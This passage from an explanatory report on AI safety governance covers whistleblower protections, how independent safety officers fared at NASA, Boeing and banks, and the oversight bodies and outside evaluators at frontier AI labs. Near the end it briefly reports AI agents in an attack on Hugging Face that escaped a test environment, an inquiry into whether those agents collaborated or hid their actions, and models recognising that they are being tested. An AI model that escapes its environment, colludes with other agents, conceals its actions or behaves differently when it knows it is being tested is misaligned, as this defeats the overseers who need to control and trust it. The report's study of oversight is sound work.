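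A company can fit such a policy to the way it works and change it quickly when it finds a problem. But it can also weaken the policy or interpret it in its own favour, and the people who decide whether the company has retaliated usually work for it. Publishing the policy helps because employees can compare how they were treated with what the company promised. In California, a promise in a large developer's published framework may also have legal force, because breaking the framework violates state law.

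### Security staff and the duty not to mislead investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, sometimes protects security staff. It covers employees of listed companies who tell a manager, Congress or a federal agency about conduct they reasonably believe is securities fraud. If a company assures investors that its systems are secure while its head of security knows they aren't, his warning may count as a report of securities fraud.

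Peiter Zatko ran security at Twitter until the company dismissed him in January 2022. That July he filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. He said Twitter had misled investors and regulators about serious security weaknesses, including how many employees could reach sensitive systems. Twitter said that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies. The Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had already agreed to pay him about $7 million to settle a dispute over his pay, under terms that still let him complain to the government and testify to Congress. He testified in September 2022. In the three years after his testimony, the SEC does not appear to have announced any case against Twitter over his claims.

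Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, under Sarbanes-Oxley in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that Meta retaliated after he warned its leaders. He had also complained to the SEC before he lost his job. Meta denies the claims, says it dismissed him for poor performance, and points out that labour officials found no retaliation. He could still sue despite that finding because a federal court considers such a claim afresh.

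Both men argued that bad security had made the company's public statements false. Safety researchers at Google and Meta could make the same argument if their employer falsely claimed that a model had passed a test. Anthropic's staff probably gained this protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its staff rely more on the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who take evidence of securities fraud to the SEC but not those who only tell a manager.

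Whistleblower law on securities fraud protects honesty towards investors, so it benefits the public only when that honesty also serves the public interest. A company that tells investors its models might kill people has not misled them, so an employee who believes the warning has no fraud to report.

### A researcher talks to an outside evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco discovers that her company released a model without running a test that its published framework requires. She tells an evaluator at an outside organisation, and the company fires her. The table compares telling the evaluator with reporting the same facts through an official route.

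| Rules | Telling only the evaluator | Official route for the same facts |
|---|---|---|
| California law | No protection, because the evaluator is neither a public authority nor someone at the company | The attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, if her employer is a large developer |
| Federal bill, if passed | No protection for the conversation | A regulator, Congress or a manager, if she reasonably believes that the company also broke federal law or ignored a substantial danger |
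| EU rules, if they applied to her | Probably no protection, because a private tip is neither an official report nor a public disclosure | The company's channel or the authorities, if the missed test also breached the AI Act |
| Company policy | Depends on whether the company had authorised the conversation | The internal hotline, or whichever manager the policy names |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No protection for the conversation | The SEC, Congress or a manager, if the company is listed and she reasonably believes it defrauded investors |

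California's law is stronger than the federal bill in one respect, because it makes breaching the published framework illegal. An employee who reports a skipped test therefore doesn't have to show that skipping it was dangerous. Under the federal bill, she would have to show that it broke federal law or posed a substantial and specific danger.

Reporting to the attorney general as well would not make the conversation with the evaluator safe. The company could say it dismissed her for the conversation, not the report, but would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. It might win if it had a written rule and a record of enforcing it, but proof would be difficult if it had no clear rule and had tolerated similar conversations. She would do better to go to the attorney general first and get legal advice before speaking to anyone else.

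Evaluators also have little protection. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation organisations from retaliation, even when they help a government investigation. AIWI's amendment would let evaluators with a written access agreement report what they learn, but would not by itself make it safe for a researcher to disclose information to them.

Legislators have some reason to prefer public officials as recipients of disclosures, because officials work under legal duties of confidentiality. But an outside evaluator may understand within an hour why the missing test mattered, while the attorney general's office might have to hire someone to explain it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. These laws would have given them little protection for talking to outside safety organisations, whether or not they passed on anything confidential.

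### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblower cases from other fields, drawn at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit, and the other on Wikipedia. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. The researchers spent up to three hours on each case, recording dozens of details from interviews and press reports. Where they couldn't establish a fact in every case, they gave a range.

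| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| A grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
| Money among the motives | 27% |
| Retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

Half of these people made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. This suggests that ignoring an internal warning may only delay an external one. Besides retaliation, many had to overcome social pressure and doubts that anyone would act.

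The sample can't show what makes people speak up, because it leaves out those who noticed wrongdoing and kept quiet. It also contains only reports that succeeded, and the lists favour famous cases. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. Retaliation may attract publicity, so the true rate of retaliation could be lower. Even if the sample were random, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

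Whistleblowers' motives are harder to establish than their dismissals. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to avoid relying only on what whistleblowers said about themselves. They found mainly moral motives, as did a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers that they cite. The finding fits Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his OpenAI shares, but it doesn't mean that most people with a moral objection will report what they object to.

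Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the SEC does (10–30%). Such rewards would need much larger fines than those in California's SB 53. Its maximum penalty is $1 million, and 30% of that is $300,000, which would hardly influence a researcher with $20 million in shares at stake. Under the fine AIWI proposes, a 10% reward for a report about a company of OpenAI's size could reach $40 million.

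### Leaks, trade secrets and false reports

Companies reasonably worry that protecting whistleblowers will encourage leaks, since an employee may misjudge which details would help a competitor. This is a stronger argument against protecting disclosures regardless of who receives them than against protecting reports to a public authority. A safe way to report to officials may even reduce leaks, because a worried employee with nobody to tell has more reason to call a journalist. But the officials must be able to act, because an employee who expects the attorney general's office to ignore her report may still choose the journalist.

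Since 2016, federal trade secrets law has allowed a person to reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if she does so solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover dangers that are legal, which is the same gap the *Right to Warn* signatories complained about. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats the secrecy of commercial algorithms as a central obstacle to holding companies accountable, and proposes whistleblower protection as one remedy. Katyal is mainly concerned with discrimination, but outsiders would find it just as hard to discover a secret test result about a dangerous capability.

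Some reports will be mistaken or malicious. The usual safeguard is the reasonable-belief standard, which protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who invent claims. The EU also requires member countries to penalise people who knowingly make false reports. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely lead to punishment. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. An AI office would need enough expert staff to sort the reports, and an innocent company would still have to spend time answering some of them.

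A whistleblower's grudge is a poor reason to dismiss their report. At least a third of the whistleblowers in the study had a grudge, and all of them had reported successfully.

Employers may worry more about an employee who expects to lose his job and makes a report to protect himself. Twitter and Meta both said they dismissed their security chiefs for poor performance. SB 53 lets a developer dismiss someone for unrelated reasons, but the high standard of proof favours companies that recorded their complaints about the employee before he made his report. It may also make a cautious company keep a bad employee longer than it should. That seems acceptable if the same rule protects someone who has found a serious danger, though it will be harder on small developers than on large ones.

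## Safety officers at NASA, Boeing, banks and technology firms

Whistleblower laws help safety staff mainly after an employer has ignored or punished them. Older industries have also tried to make such staff independent enough to be effective from the start. NASA reorganised its safety staff after two shuttle disasters, the American aviation regulator relies on engineers whom Boeing pays, and banks employ risk officers to restrain their traders. The best evidence comes from polluting factories in India, where researchers changed the rules for some auditors but not others.

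### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F, because cold might stop the rubber O-rings between the booster segments from holding back hot gas. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

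The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch as a probable case of misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she changed her mind after reading the original documents, which showed that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she attributed the disaster to a mistake rather than wrongdoing. She called the process behind it the "normalisation of deviance", in which people in an organisation gradually come to treat departures from its standards as normal.

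The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, so the first eroded ring violated the specification. Engineers studied it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much erosion, and let the next flight go ahead. The shuttle's safe return seemed to prove them right. After that, they compared new damage with earlier flights instead of the specification, so the amount they would accept could keep growing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, compares this body of experience to an elastic waistband. The month before Challenger's last launch, NASA closed the joint's entry in its problem-reporting system.

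The shuttle fleet had made 24 safe flights by then, which was much weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. Even if every launch had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 launches without a disaster would be about 62%.

Normalisation of deviance can happen without anyone having a bad motive or a separate interest. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's argument that engineers and managers together came to define the problem in a way that let them carry on. An in-house critic who attends the same meetings for years will probably adjust with everyone else, even if nobody can fire her. Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than the final hours, when the engineers did object. They lacked the data to persuade NASA that launching was unsafe, but NASA could have asked for evidence that it was safe.

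### Who paid for safety on the shuttle

Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during the launch and made a hole in the left wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. NASA had kept flying shuttles after a large piece hit one of the boosters in October 2002.

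While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle's wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have provided the evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff in the relevant meetings were "largely silent".

After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA and independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA created the office but didn't give it direct authority. In 1990 government auditors found that safety offices at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA never centralised the funding, and the problem remained in 2003.

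Under this system, the shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from each centre. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at different points in the safety process, and was expected to assess his own activities independently. Safety staff also lacked the means to do detailed analysis themselves, so they could only approve the programme's engineering or argue against it in a committee where the other side nearly always had more information. Because the shuttle's safety staff lacked independence in several ways, it is hard to say how much harm the funding did by itself.

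### The independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each launch was ready. Only the authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement.

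The power to grant or refuse waivers matters most. If an independent authority holds it, the programme manager needs that authority's agreement before the shuttle can fly with a part that may be dangerous. A safety adviser without this power can only try to persuade the manager to stop. NASA had granted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than a third of them had gone unreviewed for ten years.

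The board took its models from organisations that already worked this way. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves at least eight years, which makes it harder to remove someone for an unwelcome decision. Its leaders tell managers to look for objections when nobody raises any. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, has its own laboratories and analysts. The launches it verified had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

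These comparisons are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of independence. The board looked for organisations with good safety records, and the Navy and Air Force may also have spent more on each reactor or rocket. A fairer test would also include organisations that had an independent authority and still suffered a disaster.

NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, called the technical authority one of the board's most difficult recommendations, according to SpaceNews. In 2004 he appointed a retired admiral, Walter Cantrell, to set it up. NASA gave named experts authority over particular systems or fields of engineering. Their funding came from a headquarters pool, and they did not report to the managers whose projects they judged. The group monitoring NASA's return to flight thought this met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef. But on the first flight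 after the reforms, in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off another part of the tank, and BTW Media reports that NASA had to pause and redesign again.

In 2006 a new administrator moved the authority from the named experts into NASA's existing engineering departments, but kept it outside the programme managers' chain of command. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes a later version with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. In 2017 the agency began reviewing whether the system still did what the Columbia board intended, according to minutes of a meeting about the review (NASA, 2018).

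In February 2026 NASA announced that its outside safety panel had listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, along with its workforce and budgets. According to SpaceQ, the panel warned that NASA was losing the technical oversight it needed as its staff shrank towards its smallest size since 1960.

The shuttle's later record can't show whether the reforms worked. NASA flew it 22 more times without losing anyone before retiring it in 2011. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68% even with no improvement.

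### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. Suppose Boeing redesigns a door latch. A Boeing engineer tests it, and a colleague authorised by the FAA checks the results against the agency's rules. If the colleague signs a finding that the latch complies, the FAA can accept that finding without repeating the test.

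These employees belong to Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization unit. They know the aircraft better than an outsider could, but Boeing pays them and largely controls their careers. Unlike AI safety staff, they have a formal duty to a public authority.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) concluded that problems with the delegated system, in which Boeing employees made decisions for the FAA, were key contributing factors. By then the FAA had opened two investigations into possible violations in Boeing's unit. The investigations reportedly concerned "undue pressure", meaning attempts by managers to influence those employees' decisions.

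Boeing had evidence before the 737 MAX crashes that some employees involved in safety approvals felt pressured. In November 2016 it surveyed such employees across a range of airliners, and about one in three respondents had felt potential undue pressure, according to Bloomberg. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 80% were nonetheless confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with it. Employees can know how to report pressure and still worry about how their managers will react.

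The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. It gave the FAA a say in who joins the unit and made it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with the unit's work. In an FAA survey in mid-2021, 35% of respondents still raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to The Daily Herald's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. In a letter quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021), the FAA official overseeing Boeing wrote that the way the company appointed and managed the unit's members left "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence".

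Boeing later reorganised the unit's management. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported that this had reduced but not removed the opportunities for retaliation, because managers could still influence an employee's salary and furlough ranking. A survey by a consultancy working for Boeing found that 24.1% of respondents expressed some concern. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* says that some still feared retaliation but that the number of concerns appeared to be falling.

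The three surveys asked different questions, so the fall from about a third to about a quarter is weak evidence of improvement. People who fear their employer may also be less frank in a survey it has commissioned. The panel's finding is more informative because it shows what the reform left unchanged. Congress had strengthened the FAA's role in appointments and banned interference, but Boeing still paid the staff and could rank them for furlough. A manager could therefore still punish someone through a pay review without mentioning safety.

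### Risk officers and bank losses

A bank's chief risk officer estimates how much the bank could lose and tries to keep its traders and lenders within limits. Some of these officers are senior executives, and others have little influence. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli used these differences to test whether the officer's standing affects how much risk a bank takes.

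Ellul and Yerramilli built an index for more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies, covering 1995 to 2010. It recorded whether each bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the board's risk committee, including its members' banking experience and how often it met. They combined these measures using a statistical method that weights each one according to how the measures vary together.

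The main measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

The index treats high pay as a sign of strength, while people usually suspect that high pay buys an overseer's loyalty. Both can be right, since a risk officer who earns nearly as much as the head of trading is harder to ignore, but she will still be cautious about challenging someone who helps to set her bonus.

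The correlation may not mean that strong risk officers prevent losses. A cautious bank is likely to appoint a powerful risk officer and to avoid risky mortgages, and it might have avoided them without one. Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences in culture between banks. But a new chief executive could promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and the officer would then appear responsible for the chief executive's decision.

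In a 2012 study of American lenders, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the financial crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. This fits the idea that it helps if risk officers can bypass management, though cautious banks may also be more likely to set up such reporting lines.

These results may also apply less well to AI because of who bears the harm. Most of the losses in these studies fell on the banks and their shareholders, so a good risk officer saved the employer money. An AI safety researcher may be trying to prevent harm that would fall mainly on people outside her company, which gives the company less reason to want her to succeed.

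### An experiment with pollution auditors

Factories have the same problem with pollution, since other people breathe most of it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the regulator on 473 of these factories. They chose about half at random for a new system.

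| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a fee it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee |
| Checks on accuracy | Rarely any | Independent staff repeated some of the measurements |
| Bonus | None | Extra pay for accurate reports in the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the tiny particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false reading would please a client without attracting attention.

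The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest reductions at the worst polluters. This fall was modest compared with the change in reporting, probably because the regulator mostly punished the most extreme violations, which gave other factories little reason to clean up.

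The researchers assigned factories to the new system at random, so the experiment is much stronger evidence of causation than the bank studies or the history of NASA. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all the changes. Paying auditors from a central fund, for example, might have achieved little if nobody had repeated their measurements.

The auditors were also outsiders with many clients, while an employee has only one employer. Randomly assigning safety staff to rival AI companies would be impractical, so the experiment is more relevant to outside evaluators than to in-house staff. It also depended on a legal limit, a cheap way to repeat a measurement and a regulator that could close a factory.

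### When security chiefs are personally liable

Punishing individuals for what they hide gives them a strong personal interest, separate from their employer's. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million of Uber's users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating an earlier breach, and Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, had testified in that investigation days before he learned of the new one. His team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC or the people affected.

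A new chief executive disclosed the breach in 2017 and dismissed Sullivan. A jury convicted him in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Sullivan's supporters pointed out that he had told the previous chief executive, whom prosecutors never charged.

Sullivan's crime was hiding the breach, though some security chiefs took the case as a warning that they could go to prison for being hacked. The difference affects how other people will behave. Suppose a security chief discovers a breach and will lose $1 million in earnings if he discloses it, or $5 million if he hides it and someone finds out. Considering only his own money, he will hide it if he thinks the chance of discovery is below 20%.

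Suppose the law also fines him $2 million for allowing the breach, however it comes to light. Disclosing the breach then costs him $3 million and being caught hiding it costs $7 million, so he will hide it if the chance of discovery is below about 43%. If the law instead drops that fine and doubles the cost of being caught hiding the breach from $5 million to $10 million, he will hide it only if that chance is below 10%. Penalties for concealment therefore encourage disclosure, which penalties for the original failure can discourage.

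In 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company, and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security before and after a major Russian hack. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

Even a small risk of prosecution could change the daily work of security staff. It gives them a reason to report problems to their superiors in writing, so that they can prove it later, but also a reason to avoid investigating anything they would then have to report. A company's lawyers may want fewer written warnings, because the same records could show that the company knew about a problem. California's SB 53 fines AI developers and not their staff, so a safety researcher who signs an inaccurate assessment has less to fear from the law than from her employer.

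### Differences from AI developers

AI developers have begun to create committees and officers like those in older industries, but an independent officer can do little without a standard to enforce. NASA's technical authority could refuse a waiver because the shuttle had written requirements, and Gujarat's auditors could measure smoke against a legal limit. AI companies mostly write their own limits and can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to halt risky development. An officer who can refuse waivers has much less power if management can rewrite the requirements.

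AI safety research also has no licensing body. A doctor who falsifies a safety record can lose the right to work for any hospital, so she has a reason to refuse, and her employer can't remove it. An AI researcher has only her reputation among colleagues, who disagree about what a responsible researcher should do. American law doesn't require a licence for most engineers at aircraft manufacturers or for bank risk officers, so one may not be essential. But Boeing's delegated engineers have authority from the FAA, which can withdraw it if they misuse it.

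AI developers have also had few serious accidents to learn from. The Navy started its submarine safety programme two months after losing the USS Thresher in 1963, and still uses the case in training. The attack on Hugging Face gave developers a similar case to study. It can help them prevent another escape from a test environment, but it is much less useful for estimating how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon.

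Without a record of accidents, safety staff have to judge which oddities are warnings, and normalisation of deviance begins with those judgements. Jacob Coxon at Anthropic sees models recognise that they are being tested every day. This may turn out to be harmless, but engineers who see something every day will find it hard to stay alarmed by it. Before each test, a developer could write down which results would stop a release, and it could have someone who hasn't worked with the model review every exception.

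## Internal oversight posts and outside evaluators working inside the labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have people above their safety teams who review signs of danger in a new model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the chief executive, and the non-profit board has a Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors. Google DeepMind uses councils of its own senior staff for this review. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also began letting evaluators from outside organisations work in their offices.

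### The oversight bodies

The table applies the five tests of independence to these bodies, using rules the companies published between 2023 and 2025. The companies have since changed some of these rules, and Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. The row on the Safety Advisory Group follows legal researcher Nicholas Caputo's account in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024).

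| Body | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who pays | What it sees | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | The chief executive, after consulting the board | No stated protection; members rotate yearly | OpenAI, in salary and shares | Test results from the safety teams | Company leaders and the board |
| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI | The non-profit's board | The non-profit's board | Belongs to a non-profit whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares | Reports it requests from the company | The non-profit's board |
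| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Anthropic | No stated protection | Anthropic, in salary and shares | Internal test reports and staff complaints about breaches of the policy | The board |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Trustees serve one-year terms; a large majority of shareholders can change the trust | Trustees hold no Anthropic shares | What Anthropic sends it | Nobody above it |
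| Safety councils, Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, from its senior staff | Google's management | Google, in salary and shares | Internal test results | Google's management |

Caputo objects to the Safety Advisory Group mainly because the chief executive picks its members, who tell the board about his own models. If the testers think a model is dangerous and the advisory group disagrees, the group can recommend doing nothing. The board can overrule management, but it relies on the same group to tell it when it might need to.

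If an unwelcome finding has to get past the testers' manager, the advisory group and the chief executive, and each passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the board only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), even though nobody in the chain suppresses very much. If the testers' manager could write to the board directly, the finding would reach it 80% of the time.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds allow. OpenAI promised this to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so management would struggle to withdraw the power quietly. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a university professor who sits on the non-profit's board but not the corporation's, though most of the non-profit's other directors sat on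 both at the time. The committee's members still need the company to tell them what its tests found.

Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Kaplan is a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, so he understands the models and the chief executive can't easily ignore him. But he also helps lead the research he oversees, and his founder's shareholding gives him a lot to lose if the company does badly.

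The Long-Term Benefit Trust does best on appointment and pay. It exercises its power mainly by electing directors, which is too slow to affect a launch a week away. It can also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and wants it to do so at least next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report in the autumn.

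Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, one or more internal councils must approve the response plan for a model that nears a danger threshold. One of these is the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg. The power to approve plans gives the councils more control than they would have as advisers, but all of their authority comes from the management of Google and Google DeepMind.

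There seems to be no public case of any of these bodies stopping a release that management wanted. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. Amodei himself announced Anthropic's training delay in November 2026, and OpenAI did not say who decided to slow work on its new model in August 2026. This record is hard to interpret, because a committee would never stop a release if management always satisfied it in advance or if it always gave way.

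### From a test result to a release

The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows who had the final say at Anthropic. In one of the company's tests, people tried to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as well as those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, though it did not conclude that the model had done so.

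Under the policy at the time, the decision was up to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to tell the board and the trust before the release but did not need consent from either. Anthropic released the model with the stricter safeguards, which included better protection for its weights and filters against questions about such weapons.

This was a cautious decision, and it had a downside for Anthropic because filters block some harmless questions and annoy customers. But Kaplan and Amodei, who made it, are co-founders with large shareholdings. If they had concluded that the model was safe enough without the extra safeguards, they could have released it through the same procedure. The outcome is therefore rather weak evidence that the procedure would restrain someone less careful, though it is good evidence about their own judgement in May 2025.

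OpenAI's procedure is similar. Under its 2025 preparedness framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision on a release. The important difference is that a committee above him can halt the release if it hears about the problem in time.

### Making the safety staff into an independent agency

Caputo would give AI safety staff some of the protections that American law has given agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The president can't dismiss the Fed's governors without cause. They serve staggered 14-year terms, so no single president can quickly replace them all. The Fed also funds itself from interest on government securities instead of asking Congress for money each year.

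Caputo suggests that OpenAI's board should have to approve members of the Safety Advisory Group. At present, the chief executive only consults the board about them. Members of the group and of the preparedness team would have protection against removal, and a separate fund that does not depend on the company's growth would pay for both bodies. He thinks Anthropic and Google DeepMind could create similar structures.

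Board approval is easy to require and would help most where the board is independent. Protection against removal is harder to design than it looks, because management can leave a protected person in place and abolish the team around her, or move her to work that could not delay a launch. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times since Caputo wrote. A useful rule would have to protect the team's duties as well as its members.

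The fund would need about $300 million a year to replace OpenAI safety staff's shares with cash of the same value, assuming they receive the company's average stock pay for 2025. This is affordable, at less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue, and the switch to cash would remove most of the staff's financial interest in the share price. But the team would still depend on management for access to unreleased models, as Superalignment did.

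Caputo admits that independent safety staff would mean more resistance for executives and leave the company less money and effort for useful products. He also admits that American courts have been turning against independent agencies for much the same reasons, at least since the Supreme Court decided *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020. But he argues that a president and an agency are both supposed to serve the public, whereas an AI company's profits can conflict with the public good, so protecting the people who look after the public good is easier to justify in a company than in a government.

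That answer seems right about why a company needs such protection, but it leaves open who would enforce the protection. Congress wrote the Federal Reserve's protections into law, which a president can't repeal alone, whereas a company's board can usually repeal its own rules quickly. OpenAI's promise to the two attorneys general is easier to enforce than anything in Caputo's proposal, because people outside the company can hold it to the promise. Caputo thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

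### An internal auditor who reports to the board

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, makes a less ambitious proposal in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Many large companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups. The people who build a product manage its risks, a specialist risk team advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. The auditors are employees, but they report to the board rather than to senior management.

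An internal auditor at an AI developer could check that the company had run its tests for dangerous capabilities without repeating them. Suppose the company's policy requires a biology test before each major release. The auditor could choose ten past releases and ask for the dated results. If results for two were missing, she would tell the board, which would otherwise have heard only that the company had a testing policy. Schuett thinks such auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

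The study of American lenders, in which banks did better when the risk officer reported to the board, gives this idea some indirect support. But an internal auditor checks the company against its own standards, so if Anthropic weakens its policy, she will correctly report that the company is following it. An audit before a launch can delay it, while one afterwards comes too late to prevent any harm. Auditors would also need to see some of the company's most sensitive records, and each of them could leak those records. Schuett accepts that an audit function might not be enough but calls it an obvious first step, which is fair because companies already know how to run one.

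### What outside evaluators got

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access close to an employee's, but for an outside organisation. METR is the most prominent source of such people. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, and its president says it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

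The table compares four arrangements from 2026. Only Anthropic's October terms clearly meet the definition of an embedded evaluator. The others are shorter or narrower.

| Arrangement | People and time | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research | Escorts on site; OpenAI's own devices, which never left the building | A full private report and a broad public summary; no right to reveal redactions |
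| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, July and August | Three researchers for six days | Seven agreed questions; no use of the main model involved | OpenAI could redact non-public information; the researchers could say whether this mattered |
| Anthropic's terms of 15 October | Six METR employees | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto on findings; narrow redactions that METR can question in public |
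| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, published in November | Several months' work, with about 15 staff interviews | Some data withheld; the most sensitive topics excluded from interviews | Anthropic could redact anything; METR could say whether its findings depended on it |

OpenAI gave evaluators the least time after the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered the researchers two days in its offices and then invited them back twice. The investigation's seven questions covered which models took part, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

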